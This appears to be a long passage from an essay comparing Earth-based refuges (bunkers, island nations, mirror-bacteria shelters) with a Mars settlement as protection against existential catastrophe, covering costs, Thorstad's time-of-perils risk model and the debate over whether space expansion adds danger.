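
### Refuges that already exist

Some people already live or work in places that would protect them in a global catastrophe, and others have shelters they could enter. Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, surveyed these places to find out what a purpose-built refuge would add. His figures are now more than ten years old.

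| Existing refuge | People | How long they could stay |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal shelters | The whole population, then 7.6 million, with a million places to spare | 4.5 months of food |
| Shelters sold by Radius Engineering | About 10,000 | 6 months to 5 years, according to the company |
| Shelters sold by Vivos | Three sites for 1,000 each, one of them finished | 1 year of food |
| US nuclear submarines | 59 boats, typically with crews of over 100 | More than 90 days under water |
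| Peoples who avoid outside contact | More than 100 groups | Indefinitely, while their land supports them |

A submarine on patrol is a good refuge from a fast-moving disease because its crew is already isolated and its reactor supplies power for air and water. But the food runs out within months, and Beckstead questioned whether crews had a suitable mix of men and women to repopulate the world. Governments also keep bunkers for their leaders, but a missile attack may leave only minutes to get inside.

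*Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* (Baum, Denkenberger and Haqq-Misra, 2015) proposes refuges that do not depend on the Earth's surface at all, which would protect the occupants from dangerous survivors as well as from the catastrophe. An underground refuge could not rely on crops grown in sunlight, so Baum and colleagues suggest making food chemically. It would also overheat, because people and machines give off heat and rock carries it away slowly. The bodies of a hundred people alone produce about ten kilowatts of heat. Baum and colleagues would spread the heat through networks of pipes, or build the refuge near running groundwater or in ice.

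Islands avoid most of this engineering. In *Optimizing Island Refuges against global Catastrophic and Existential Biological Threats*, Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson scored island nations from 0 to 1 on 14 measures of how well they could preserve a technological society through a catastrophic pandemic. Australia came first with 0.71, followed by New Zealand with 0.64 and Iceland with 0.58. An earlier ranking by the same researchers gave the same order. According to the University of Otago, they considered only islands with more than 250,000 people, because a larger population is more likely to be able to restart civilisation. The university says Australia did well because it produces far more food and energy than it needs.

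These scores depend on the measures the researchers chose and how they combined them, so the gap between Australia and New Zealand should not count for much. The general case for large islands is stronger. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of research on regional resilience, explains that the surrounding sea moderates the climate and makes borders easier to close. It also warns that an island without its own fuel and medicine industries could soon struggle, and that very small islands are exposed to tsunamis and rising seas. Even so, Australia already has more than 25 times as many people as Musk's planned city would, along with farms, mines and hospitals.

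### When a refuge would make the difference

Beckstead set out three conditions for a refuge to be useful: a global catastrophe must occur, the people in the refuge must survive it, and they must then be able to help civilisation recover when those outside could not do so alone. He asked which catastrophes could meet the last two conditions, leaving aside how likely each one was.

Many catastrophes would do too much damage for a refuge to help. A hostile AI or an alien invasion, for example, would probably destroy the refuge too. Others, such as earthquakes and hurricanes, are too small to threaten civilisation worldwide. Beckstead also excluded catastrophes that work through permanent or very long-term damage to the environment, in which he included climate change and supernovae, because he thought refuges would help little against them.

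The case for building refuges would be strongest if a catastrophe could kill everyone outside them. Beckstead found only two candidates. One was a cobalt bomb, a nuclear weapon designed to spread radioactive cobalt that would take decades to decay to a safe level. Nobody is known to have built one, and the fallout would probably spread too unevenly to kill everybody. The other was a pathogen engineered for extinction. To kill everyone, it would also have to reach the hundred or more peoples who avoid outside contact, which might take a deliberate effort, such as spraying their land from aircraft.

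A food crisis is a more plausible case. A refuge would add almost nothing to the world's food supply, but it might keep some food from being spread among too many people. Suppose the world had enough food to keep one billion people alive through five years of failed harvests. If eight billion people shared it equally, it would run out in seven and a half months and everyone would starve. People in a hidden, well-stocked refuge could survive. So could an armed group that seized a grain store and refused to share it, which is why Beckstead doubted that the people in the refuge would be the only survivors.

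The remaining case is a social collapse in which many people survive but cannot restart industry. Beckstead expected more than one person in 10,000 to survive such a collapse. With today's population that would be over 800,000 people, nearly as many as in Musk's Martian city, and they would have most of the world's buildings, roads and mines. People in a refuge would own a tiny share of what was left, but they would be better organised, because their farmers, engineers, tools and food would already be in one place and under one plan.

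Beckstead concluded that refuges were very unlikely to hold the only survivors of a sudden catastrophe and somewhat unlikely to be crucial after a food crisis or collapse. He guessed that preventing pandemics and nuclear war, or learning to produce food quickly without normal farming, would do more good than building refuges.

His analysis also counts against a settlement on Mars, which is unnecessary for survival if enough people live through the disaster on Earth. Its advocates can reply that an independent city would have working factories and trained specialists, which scattered survivors on Earth would lack. Sandberg similarly says that a stricken world would have somebody to send relief. That relief would be valuable, but ships take months to arrive, and Australia could send help sooner.

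### Which refuge works against which danger

An asteroid destroys the area around the impact, and a large one also raises enough dust to dim the Sun. If shelters were built on different continents, some would survive the blast, because one asteroid cannot strike them all. The survivors would then need stored food. At 0.6 kilograms of dry food a day, a ten-year supply weighs about 2.2 tonnes per person, which a warehouse can easily hold. A Mars settlement would escape both the blast and the darkness, but such a small risk hardly justifies the extra cost.

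A supervolcano also kills mainly by blocking sunlight. Humanity survived the Toba eruption about 74,000 years ago without stored grain or greenhouses. *Impact of the Tambora volcanic eruption of 1815 on islands* cites an ice-core study in which 60% of 1,850 eruptions were in the northern hemisphere, so a southern island may be slightly more likely to be far from the next one. A refuge anywhere would still need food for several years of poor harvests.

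Nuclear war threatens the same kind of darkness, and attackers would also choose targets deliberately. *Public health and nuclear winter* explains that burning cities may send smoke into the stratosphere, where rain cannot wash it out, so the cold could last for years. Bunkers protect people from blast and fallout, but those in Switzerland had food for less than five months. Large southern islands are better suited to a long emergency. Boyd and Wilson (2022) argue in *Island refuges for surviving nuclear winter and other abrupt sun-reducing catastrophes* that some of these islands might survive and help restart civilisation elsewhere. Even a society that can feed itself may fail, however, if it cannot replace the fuel and machinery it used to import.

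Engineered pandemics matter most because, by Ord's estimates, they account for most of the risk that a settlement could clearly reduce. The right refuge depends on how the disease spreads. If it passes only from person to person, an island that closes its borders early enough can keep it out. But a disease with a long symptom-free phase could arrive before anyone noticed, so at least one refuge would have to stay isolated all the time. Sandberg points out that spacecraft impose a quarantine automatically. A reader of the 2019 debate between Nick D and Rob S added that a shelter on Earth could match Mars's isolation only by enforcing it as a policy, which is harder to maintain when the nearest town is an hour away.

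### Living sealed off from the air

Living on an island or in an isolated tribe would not protect people from an organism that lived in soil, water and dust. Mirror bacteria are the example that worries biologists most. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like a left or right glove, and those of a mirror bacterium would have the opposite handedness. Nobody has built such an organism, but immune systems and natural predators might fail to recognise it, so it could spread through the environment and infect people, animals and plants. Beckstead had mentioned this sort of environmental route only as a possibility.

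*Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense* (Patel, Milton and colleagues, 2025), a report from the research organisation RAND, calculates what a building would need to keep such bacteria out. It assumes that outdoor air contains an average of 10,000 bacteria per cubic metre in the first year and that inhaling a single one causes infection. A person breathes about one cubic metre of air an hour, or 8,760 a year, and so would inhale 87.6 million bacteria in that year without protection. Shelter and breathing equipment together must therefore cut exposure by a factor of roughly 100 million.

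The design has two layers. Workers would seal a warehouse or gymnasium and supply it with air through two high-grade filters in a row. If each filter lets through one particle in 10,000, the pair lets through one in 100 million. Fans would keep the pressure inside slightly higher than outside, so air leaks outwards through any gap. Tents inside the building would have another filter, and people would eat and sleep in them without masks. In theory, the tents would reduce exposure by a factor of four trillion, far more than necessary.

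The weak point is that some people would have to go outside to maintain power stations and deliver food. Under the formula that Patel and colleagues use, a worker who spends four hours a day outdoors would need breathing equipment with a protection factor of at least 14.6 million (they print 43.8 million, which corresponds to twelve hours a day). No filtering mask comes close to either figure. Fully sealed suits with their own air supply might, but nobody has established how well they perform. Patel and colleagues recommend building and testing prototypes, and assume that medical treatments could be ready after a year if enough essential workers survive.

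*A mirror bio shelter might cost as little as USD10,000* describes a cheaper shelter that is already on its way to market. It is made of inflatable plastic and stands inside a garage or barn, which protects it from gusts strong enough to push outside air through a gap. Its designer wants to cut exposure by a factor of 100 trillion, nearly a million times RAND's requirement. The target is higher mostly because the designer assumes a thousand times as many bacteria in the air and accepts only a 1% chance that one gets in, whereas RAND accepts an average of one per person. In tests, filters at old plutonium plants achieved a factor of about a trillion on average and ten billion at worst. These tests are the best available evidence, and the inflatable shelter would have to perform far better than those filters did.

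Materials for a six-person shelter would cost $46,400, or $7,733 per person, excluding labour. The price is low enough for governments to consider building thousands, but the occupants would still need somewhere to live afterwards. *The Four Pillars*, a proposal for defending whole populations, says that staying inside is not a long-term strategy. It prioritizes keeping society running, and estimates that respirators for 30 million American workers would cost under $500 million, or less than $17 each.

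If mirror bacteria made Earth's open air deadly for centuries, Mars would have an advantage, because its air, though unable to support life, contains nothing that infects people as far as anyone knows. Even then, a sealed building on Earth would be easier to maintain. Its fans would need to hold a pressure difference of perhaps 100 pascals against the wind, while a Martian building filled with air at normal Earth pressure would have to hold about 100,000. The settlement would also have to be fully independent of Earth before the bacteria appeared.

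### A hostile state

Distance is most useful against an enemy who wants to kill the survivors. A bunker cannot move, and its location may not stay secret. The United States hid a shelter for Congress under a hotel in West Virginia for decades until a journalist exposed it in the 1990s. A submarine is much harder to find, but it eventually has to return to port for food. An island country can be a target like any other country.

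Mars is out of range of every existing nuclear missile, although rockets that can carry settlers can also carry warheads. An attack would take months to arrive, so settlers would have months of warning. Nick D and Rob S think a colony there would be a low-priority target in a war. Sandberg's sceptical reader argued that anyone able to kill the people in every bunker and submarine could hit Mars as well. This is plausible for an enemy trying to cause human extinction. In an ordinary war, where each side attacks what threatens it, Mars would probably be safer than anywhere on Earth except a neutral country far from the fighting.

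### The price of a place

Nick D and Rob S published figures for both options in 2019. For the shelter, they used the cost of the world's largest office building, about $1 billion in 2019 dollars, and estimated that it had room for 4,000 families of four. For Mars, they used Musk's estimate for a self-sustaining city of a million people.

| | Shelter on Earth | City on Mars |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | $1 billion | $100 billion to $10 trillion |
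| People | 16,000 | 1 million |
| Cost per person | $62,500 | $100,000 to $10 million |
| What the figure covers | Constructing the building | Transport to Mars, if SpaceX cuts its costs as planned |
| What it leaves out | Food and energy production, medical facilities | Developing and constructing the city |

At the low end of Musk's range, a place on Mars would cost 1.6 times as much as one in the shelter, but that figure looks too optimistic. A million settlers might need 220,000 Starship launches, counting ten tanker flights for each ship. If each launch lifts 100 tonnes at SpaceX's target price of $185 a kilogram, transport alone would cost about $4 trillion, or $4 million a settler, which is 65 times the price of a place in the shelter.

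Comparing cost per person also makes Mars look cheaper than it is, because a settlement there has to be large to survive alone. Nick D and Rob S scaled Musk's figure down to 16,000 people and got $1.6 billion to $160 billion, but by Musk's own reckoning a settlement that small could not survive without outside help. A shelter on Earth can be small because its occupants expect to go outside eventually and use what is left of the world. The smallest workable shelter therefore costs $1 billion, while the smallest workable Mars settlement costs at least $100 billion. Even if sealing the shelter and equipping it to produce food multiplied its price by ten, it would cost no more than a tenth as much as the settlement.

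Shelters on Earth would also reduce the benefit of a settlement in space. Under the earlier assumptions, a Mars settlement that might become independent by 2070 would lower the risk from dangers other than AI by about 0.14 percentage points. If shelters would already save humanity in half of the cases where the settlement would, the settlement would lower that risk by only 0.07 points.

### What speaks for space

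Nick D and Rob S wrote their essay as an adversarial collaboration, in which two people who disagree investigate a question together and publish a joint answer. One began in favour of shelters on Earth and the other in favour of colonies in space. They agreed that shelters and colonies offered similar protection, though colonies were slightly better in a few scenarios and much more expensive. The advocate of space conceded that people should build shelters on Earth first.

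The advocate of shelters also conceded, but for a different reason, which the advocate thought was enough to decide the debate. A government that loses interest in a shelter can close it and send everyone home. Closing a Mars colony would mean spending billions of dollars over several years to bring the settlers back. That expense might keep the colony going, while a shelter would close in the first round of budget cuts.

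This is a good point, but it proves less than claimed. A government that would not pay to bring the settlers home might also stop paying for their supplies, and they would then die if the colony could not yet survive alone. Shelters can also last a long time if the law protects them. Since 1978, Switzerland has required home builders to provide a fallout shelter or pay a fee. But no one lives in the Swiss shelters, so no one would already be inside if a disaster came without warning. A space settlement would always be occupied, which is an advantage over an empty bunker but not over Australia.

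People might fund a settlement for reasons other than reducing risk. Baum and colleagues suggest adding refuges to space missions that already have scientific, political or commercial goals. Sandberg likewise thinks much of the money for space comes from a separate budget from the money for reducing risk. If Musk would never have spent his fortune on bunkers, his spending it on Mars takes no money away from them. Nick D and Rob S were less hopeful about commerce, since they found no business in space that needed a colony. They also thought a shelter could cover some of its costs by offering cheap housing to software companies.

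Sandberg's last argument is that settling Mars would teach people how to live on a damaged Earth. Engineers may find it easier to raise money for sealed, self-sufficient habitats if the habitats are for space, and once the technology works, anyone can build it on Earth. This could be the most valuable result of a Mars programme. This is also a reason to test the habitats on Earth first. If oxygen runs low there, as it did in Biosphere 2, operators can truck in more, whereas on Mars the crew could die.

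### Whether a way out weakens prevention

People who can escape a disaster may care less about preventing it. This objection is most serious when they are rich or powerful, because their decisions affect everyone else's risk. The Economist called it ignoble to hide from extinction, and thought it better for the most capable people to share Earth's dangers than to be able to escape them.

Sandberg replied that moving away from danger is not ignoble in itself. Nobody blames Japanese villagers who settle above the stones that mark the height of past tsunamis. He also doubted that Mars would attract people looking for safety, since the journey is dangerous and life there would be hard and remote. Everybody on Earth would also gain something from belonging to a species less likely to die out.

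This answers the charge of cowardice better than it answers the worry about incentives. Even a billionaire who stays on Earth might feel less urgency about it if they believe that humanity has a backup. Suppose a refuge would save humanity in a fraction *s* of catastrophes, but its existence makes people careless and raises the chance of a catastrophe by a fraction *r*. The refuge reduces the risk of extinction only if *r* is less than *s* / (1 − *s*). For a refuge that works 10% of the time, an 11% rise in the danger cancels the benefit. The Mars settlement in the earlier example would save humanity in only 2.5% of the catastrophes that destroyed Earth alone, so a rise of 2.6% would be enough. Even a much smaller rise would mean more people dying in catastrophes that the refuge did nothing to prevent.

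Nobody has measured *r*, and it may be close to zero. The people who build refuges do not seem complacent. *Last Line of Defense*, by the designer of a shelter against mirror bacteria, says that most effort should go into prevention. But a designer who has spent years studying a danger is a poor guide to how a customer would feel. Private bunkers are a greater worry than Mars in this respect because they offer their owners a comfortable escape. By Beckstead's account, Vivos had 25,000 applications for 6,000 planned places, and about a third of the shelters Radius had built were around Washington, where many of the relevant decisions are made. A public system like Switzerland's avoids part of the problem because it has places for the whole population, not only for people who can afford a private bunker.

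## Whether spreading to many worlds lowers risk in the long run

A single settlement, ready by 2070 at best, would remove little of this century's risk. Advocates have a stronger case when they consider many centuries. If people lived on dozens of self-sufficient worlds, a disaster on one would leave the others alive, and the survivors could resettle it. For this reason, the astronomer Carl Sagan thought that any civilisation would have to become spacefaring to last. He also wrote of a "time of perils", in which a species has technology that could destroy it but has not yet learned to control it.

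According to the time of perils hypothesis, existential risk is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the coming centuries. In *High risk, low reward*, David Thorstad (2023) uses a simple model from Ord to show how much depends on this hypothesis.

### Constant risk and falling risk

Let *v* be the value of one century of human life and *r* the chance of extinction in each century, which stays the same for ever. A century counts only if humanity survives it, so the expected value of the whole future is:

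*v*(1 − *r*) + *v*(1 − *r*)² + *v*(1 − *r*)³ + … = *v*(1 − *r*) / *r*

At a risk of 20% a century, the future is worth only four centuries. At 0.1% it is worth 999.

Now imagine a project that cuts this century's risk by a fraction *f* and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of surviving this century rises by *f* × *r*. Surviving it is worth *v* for the century itself plus *v*(1 − *r*)/*r* for everything afterwards, which adds up to *v*/*r*. The project therefore gains:

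*f* × *r* × *v*/*r* = *f* × *v*

Cutting this century's risk by a given fraction is worth the same whether the risk is high or low, because a more dangerous world has more risk to remove but a shorter future to save. Halving the risk is worth half a century of value whether it starts at 20% or 2%, and even eliminating it for the century gains only one century of value. The case is weaker still for anyone who thinks the danger is great if the reduction is measured in percentage points, since removing one point is worth half a century when the risk is 2% but only a twentieth of a century when it is 20%.

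This is awkward for people who believe both that existential risk is very high and that reducing it matters more than almost anything else. The two beliefs would be compatible if the risk later fell. If it drops to *r*₂ from the next century onwards, surviving this century is worth *v*/*r*₂, and the gain from reducing this century's risk becomes *f* × *v* × *r*/*r*₂. If the risk is 20% this century and 0.1% per century afterwards, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 20 centuries instead of a tenth of one.

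If the dangerous period lasts longer, humanity has to survive more of it before reaching the safe future. With *N* dangerous centuries, including this one, the chance of surviving the others is (1 − *r*)^(*N* − 1), which shrinks quickly. Thorstad calculated what a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth, in centuries, if the risk were 20% throughout the perils:

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
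|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

For two dangerous centuries followed by a risk of 0.1%, his prose gives 160 centuries, but his formula gives 16. The gain is large only if the dangerous period ends soon and the risk afterwards is tiny.

Settlement could also make the future more valuable without making it safer. If people spread in every direction at a fixed speed, the volume they occupy would grow with the cube of time. If the value of each century grew in the same way, a 10% cut in this century's risk would be worth about 60 times as much as the present century if risk stayed at 20% per century, and more than 73,000 times as much if it stayed at 2%. Thorstad doubts that such growth will happen, because demographers expect the population to shrink and because the expansion would have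 to begin soon to affect the result much. A commenter in the online discussion *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* objected that a century could eventually be more than a billion times as valuable as it is now. This is a serious objection to calling the gains modest, but it doesn't show that settlement would make anyone safer.

### What would bring the risk down

Thorstad examines three ways the perils might end, leaving out the possibility that AI will end them. One is that humanity becomes wiser, as Sagan and Ord both hoped. For example, countries might unite and so give more weight to a danger that threatens them all. But China and India each contain over 15% of the world's people, and the United States over 4%, so uniting them with every other country would multiply the number of people each of their governments cares about by less than 25, whereas the risk may have to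 fall by a factor of hundreds or thousands.

Growing wealth might also lower risk. Leopold Aschenbrenner's economic model assumes that consumption raises existential risk and spending on safety lowers it. As people get richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they shift money to safety, and under some conditions the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments available, but objects that new technology causes more of the danger than consumption does, and that governments may spend far less on safety than is optimal in the model.

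The third is settlement, where the arithmetic looks promising. If each world independently had a 20% chance of dying out in a given century, the chance that ten worlds all died out in the same century would be one in ten million. But the risk would stay that low only if settlers kept replacing the worlds they lost. Without resettlement, ten worlds would last about 14 centuries on average before the last one died out, compared with five for a single world.

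As with Earth and Mars, these figures cannot fall below the common-cause risk. Even if that risk were only 1% a century, the future would be worth only about a hundred centuries, and the gains in Thorstad's table at 1% are small.

Thorstad expects the common-cause risk to remain high. Ord estimates that all natural dangers together have a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, while the total risk is one in six. Removing the natural dangers would therefore lower the total only from 16.67% to 16.66%. Most of the remaining risk comes from AI and engineered pandemics, and Thorstad thinks anyone able to kill everybody on Earth with a disease could probably also get it to Mars. This may not hold for an accidental outbreak, since a six-month journey is an effective quarantine, but it is a fair point about people who want to cause extinction and can launch a rocket.

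The distances between stars would give much better protection. Since nothing travels faster than light, people in one system might have years to prepare for a danger spreading from another. But the nearest star is more than four light years away, and Thorstad expects settling many systems to take many millennia. At a risk of 20% a century, humanity has about a 1% chance of surviving the first 2,000 years.

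Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, replies that humanity would survive even if only a few of its settlements did. Some might refuse all contact with other worlds, which would help keep out violent ideologies and computer viruses and might also keep out AI. Rendall adds that a few might give up modern technology altogether. That would require a planet with breathable air, and nobody knows of one within reach. Isolated settlers in the Solar System would need their own industry, so few groups could manage isolation there.

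Participants in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* also argued about how surprising a fall in risk would be. One pointed out that the risk must have been low for most of human history, or nobody would be here. If it is high now, it will either stay high or come down again, and to this participant it seemed unreasonable to give a fall less than a 10% chance without strong evidence that risk will stay high. Another replied that risk could also wander or rise and fall repeatedly, and that a quick drop to a very low level is only one way for it to come down. The first participant accepted that they had overlooked repeated rises and falls.

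Even so, a 10% chance that risk will fall to 0.1% per century after two dangerous centuries is enough to change Thorstad's result. That possibility alone makes cutting today's risk by a tenth worth 1.6 centuries, sixteen times its value under constant risk. This strengthens the case for every way of reducing risk now, including those that have nothing to do with space. To favour settlement in particular, one has to believe that settlement itself will bring the risk down.

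Another participant thought it strange to assume that the risk stays constant as the population grows, because a larger population should be harder to wipe out. Thorstad replied that humanity has a chance of lasting forever only if the risk keeps falling fast enough, and that somebody has to explain why it would. A growing number of independent worlds would explain it, provided the common-cause risk also fell.

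### How expansion could add danger

The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *Space colonization and suffering risks* (2018) that space settlement would increase the danger. Torres thinks separated populations will probably grow apart as they live in different environments, alter their bodies and minds in different ways, and develop their own languages, religions and politics, until some are different species. They will then find it hard to judge each other's intentions. Some will probably be violent, and since nobody can be sure which, even a peaceful civilisation has a reason to arm itself and perhaps to strike first.

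On Earth, people limit such conflicts with courts, police and governments. Torres takes this idea from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who thought that people without a common power to restrain them would live in constant fear of attack. A central authority governing distant worlds might learn of a crime years after it happened and need far longer to send anyone. Torres concludes that a colonised universe would be "poised and spring-loaded for violence". Torres's prediction includes suffering risks, events that would cause suffering on an astronomical scale, which some people consider worse than extinction.

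Daniel Deudney, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that expansion into space brings new weapons. He compares the settled Solar System to the islands of Polynesia "with hydrogen bombs". Besides the rockets themselves, the new weapons might include giant lasers that could strike targets across the inner Solar System about as quickly as ballistic missiles now cross continents.

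Asteroids are his most distinctive example. Settlers would want to move them for mining, and governments would want to push dangerous ones away from Earth, but the same equipment could push one towards Earth. An asteroid a kilometre across that hit at 20 kilometres a second would release about 60,000 megatons of energy, far more than all the world's nuclear weapons. Changing its speed by only about two centimetres a second, ten years ahead, would shift it by roughly the radius of the Earth, enough to turn some near misses into hits.

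Ord puts the natural risk from asteroids at one in a million this century. If there were even a two-in-a-million chance that somebody would use asteroid-steering technology to cause extinction, the technology would add more risk than it could remove. According to Thorstad, Ord therefore considers research into deflecting asteroids a bad idea.

An asteroid makes a poor weapon for most purposes because it takes years to arrive, astronomers can see it coming, and the victims may be able to deflect it. It would also devastate neutral countries. At present, everyone who could steer an asteroid lives on the planet it would hit, which gives them a strong reason not to try. A fully independent settlement would not have that reason, so the self-sufficiency that makes it useful as a backup would also make it more dangerous in a conflict.

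### Ćirković's replies

In *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković (2019) calls Torres's picture badly mistaken and objects that it treats very different kinds of colonisation as one. Messages take minutes or hours within the Solar System. Between nearby stars they would take years or decades, which he compares to the delays that ancient empires lived with. Delays reach thousands or millions of years only across a whole galaxy or between galaxies. Torres's worst predictions apply to that last case, but the argument would also rule out settling Mars. Ćirković sees no reason why a Martian colony should become a hostile species any sooner than some group on Earth.

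He also considers war between stars implausible. An expedition would take a very long time to arrive and would then face defenders with the resources of an entire planetary system. If they were losing, the defenders could destroy whatever the attackers had come for. Invaders looking for energy or material could instead go to any of the galaxy's billions of undefended stars. Fanatics might still want to impose their beliefs, but broadcasting them would take far fewer resources than sending an army.

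Torres had mentioned weapons that could destroy whole galaxies. Ćirković calculates that scattering the stars of the Milky Way would take tens of millions of years and about 6 × 10⁵⁰ joules, the energy released by converting more than 3,000 stars like the Sun entirely into energy. This rules out galaxy-destroying weapons, but a war can kill everyone on a settled planet without destroying the galaxy.

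Rendall makes a similar case against Deudney, arguing that islands can survive powerful weapons if they are far enough apart, because an attack that takes a long time to arrive gives its target time to prepare. Distance also removes reasons to fight. Bolivia and Bhutan have never gone to war, presumably because they have so little to do with each other.

These replies are convincing about interstellar war but much less so about war within the Solar System, where a missile would reach its target in months and a laser beam in minutes. Ćirković's distinction therefore also helps his opponents. It implies that Torres's predictions about distant galaxies do not apply to Mars, but Deudney's predictions still do, because they concern the next few centuries and weapons that are mostly extensions of existing ones.

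Ćirković also replies that aggression comes from natural selection. He expects descendants who are no longer biological, perhaps because they have copied their minds into computers, to be more peaceful, since they would have no genes to pass on and no territory to defend. But Torres's argument also applies to civilisations that only want to survive, because they may attack a neighbour they can't understand for fear of being attacked. Ćirković accepts that differences in goals and ideology could cause conflict too, but says his opponents have to show that such causes would dominate.

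His last major objection is that people will probably become more varied on Earth too, as they gain more control over their bodies and minds. If variety leads to war, somebody will have to suppress it on Earth, where enemies can easily reach each other. He finds that conclusion repugnant and points out that many of history's worst crimes came from attempts to force people to be alike.

Torres can partly answer this, because he attributes the danger to distance as well as variety, and a world government could keep the peace on Earth without making everyone the same. But a ban on settling space would have to be permanent. The government enforcing it would have to spend thousands of years watching everyone who could build a large rocket, and could never safely lose power. That is close to a permanent worldwide tyranny, which would itself be an existential catastrophe. A treaty delaying settlement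 by a century or two would need far less control.

Ćirković adds that a species confined to one planet will eventually meet a natural disaster it can't survive. But the traditional estimate he cites for the risk of an asteroid causing extinction, one in a hundred million each year, is too low to make space settlement urgent.

### One survivor or one aggressor

Both sides can agree about the arithmetic but disagree about which calculation applies. If the worlds serve as backups, humanity survives as long as one of them does, but in the future Torres describes, an attack by one world could kill everyone. This table uses invented figures to show how the two risks change with the number of worlds. It assumes that each world has an independent 20% chance per century of dying out and a 0.1% chance of starting a war that nobody survives.

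| Worlds | Chance that all die out separately | Chance of a war that nobody survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | Already counted in the 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 0.00001% | 1% |
| 100 | Practically zero | 9.5% |

With these numbers, settling a few worlds greatly reduces the total risk, but settling a great many reduces it less. The risk is lowest with about five worlds, at roughly 0.5% a century. This result depends heavily on the assumed chance of war. If each world had a 5% chance of starting such a war, five worlds would face a risk of almost 23%, which is higher than the risk of staying on one.

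The dispute depends mainly on whether one world could destroy all the others. Ćirković is probably right that it could not do so across interstellar space, where attackers are slow and refuges are numerous. Inside the Solar System, Deudney's argument is stronger while settlements remain few and fragile, because a handful of weapons could destroy them all.

The order of events makes this worse, because nuclear rockets, powerful lasers and equipment for moving asteroids could all exist before any settlement can survive without Earth. People would then have the extra weapons for a time without the protection of a self-sufficient settlement. A treaty that banned weapons in space and put asteroid work under international control might reduce the danger, and it would be much easier to negotiate before rival settlements exist.

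### Whether people may settle Mars at all

Some opponents of settlement mainly want to protect Mars. The philosopher Ian Stoner argues that nobody should damage an object of scientific interest in order to study it unless the work leaves its value intact and no adequate alternative exists. Mars is such an object, and a colony would dig it up and spread microbes over it, which could make it impossible to tell whether Mars ever had life of its own. Stoner concludes that people should not settle there unless some other moral reason outweighs this duty.

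Gottlieb (2019), in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, accepts the duty but argues that human survival outweighs it. He imagines archaeologists finding a new pyramid at Giza containing a vial that offers the best chance of curing cancer. They can't reach the vial without destroying the pyramid and everything else in it. He thinks most people would tell them to go ahead, even though the cure would still need billions of dollars of work and might fail. He argues that if saving many lives justifies destroying a pyramid, a better chance of saving the whole species should justify damaging Mars.

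Stoner had anticipated part of this. He thinks a Mars colony would protect people from few dangers, since settlers would take war and environmental destruction with them. He argues that the asteroid impact killed the dinosaurs "because they lacked blankets", not because they lacked a space programme. Better protections against asteroids, in his view, include telescopes to find them, equipment to redirect them, and seed banks.

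Gottlieb replies that a nuclear war on Earth need not spread to Mars, and that each of Stoner's alternatives covers fewer dangers than a colony would. He also suggests that Mars could be useful even if it isn't the final refuge, because its ice could supply fuel for journeys to a better home. He compares Mars to a pyramid that contains one essential ingredient of a cure.

The pyramid example assumes that the vial is the best chance, which is the point the two philosophers disagree about. If researchers could get nearly the same benefit from a laboratory down the road, destroying the pyramid would be much harder to defend. Large islands, bunkers and food stores are a similar alternative to a colony for most of the dangers it would address. Gottlieb recognises that a duty to settle Mars would require comparing its benefits and drawbacks with those of other projects, such as reducing nuclear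 arsenals, and he doesn't claim to have done so. His argument does succeed against Stoner's claim that people should never go, because a colony that greatly improved humanity's chances of survival would be worth some lost science.

The conflict is also smaller in practice, because a self-sufficient colony is at least decades away and scientists can search for traces of life in the meantime.

### A project that takes a century

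Even people who think settlement would reduce risk may not pay for it, because almost all of those who paid would be dead before a colony could protect anybody. *Discounting, Buck-Passing, and Existential Risk Mitigation* (Gottlieb, 2022) considers what this means for democracies. It cites an estimate that a Martian colony would need at least a hundred years to grow its own food for a million people, even if they ate plants, insects and cultured meat grown partly in 9,000 miles of tunnels.

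People commonly give distant benefits less weight than benefits today. At a discount rate of 5% a year, a benefit a hundred years away counts for only 0.76% of the same benefit now. Two surveys suggest that many people discount future lives in roughly this way. In one, people were willing to give up 45 lives a hundred years from now to save one today, and in the other, up to 243. A study that asked the question differently found a ratio of only 3.2 to one, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

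Gottlieb considers this kind of discounting morally indefensible. Applied consistently, it would justify letting somebody die today so that Cleopatra could have had an extra dessert. A better reason to discount future benefits is that people may not be around to enjoy them. Thorstad's model already accounts for this. A risk of 20% a century is equivalent to a discount rate of about 0.22% a year, so a benefit in a hundred years would keep 80% of its value. Rejecting settlement only because it takes a century requires a much higher discount rate than the risk of extinction can justify.

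Governments also have reason to wait because a country that built a colony alone would pay the full cost but share the protection with the rest of the world. The United States, with less than 5% of the world's people, would receive less than 5% of the protection. Each generation can also leave the job to the next, which will be tempted to do the same. The Apollo programme lasted little more than a decade and its main purpose was to beat the Soviet Union, so it is a weak counterexample. By 1972, over 60% of Americans in one survey thought the country was spending too much on space.

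Commerce may not provide enough reason to build a colony. Gottlieb's example is mining helium-3 on the Moon for fusion power, which would need a small outpost at most. His argument is about democracies, so it applies only partly to SpaceX, where Musk has control and can spend the profits on a distant goal. But Musk can't bind his successors, and if a colony takes a century, several of them would have to agree with him.

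Gottlieb fears that the exceptions would produce bad colonies. A country might settle Mars in a panic after discovering that an asteroid would arrive in three years, and make mistakes it could never correct. Or a totalitarian government determined to preserve itself forever might have the patience and power to establish a colony. Its settlers would depend on it for air, so the suffering Torres fears could occur within a single colony, without a war between worlds. Gottlieb would rather create official assemblies to represent future generations and advise governments. Such an assembly could consider settlement fairly, but it could also decide that future generations would prefer to have the money spent on preventing pandemics.

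## How existential-risk funders have judged these projects

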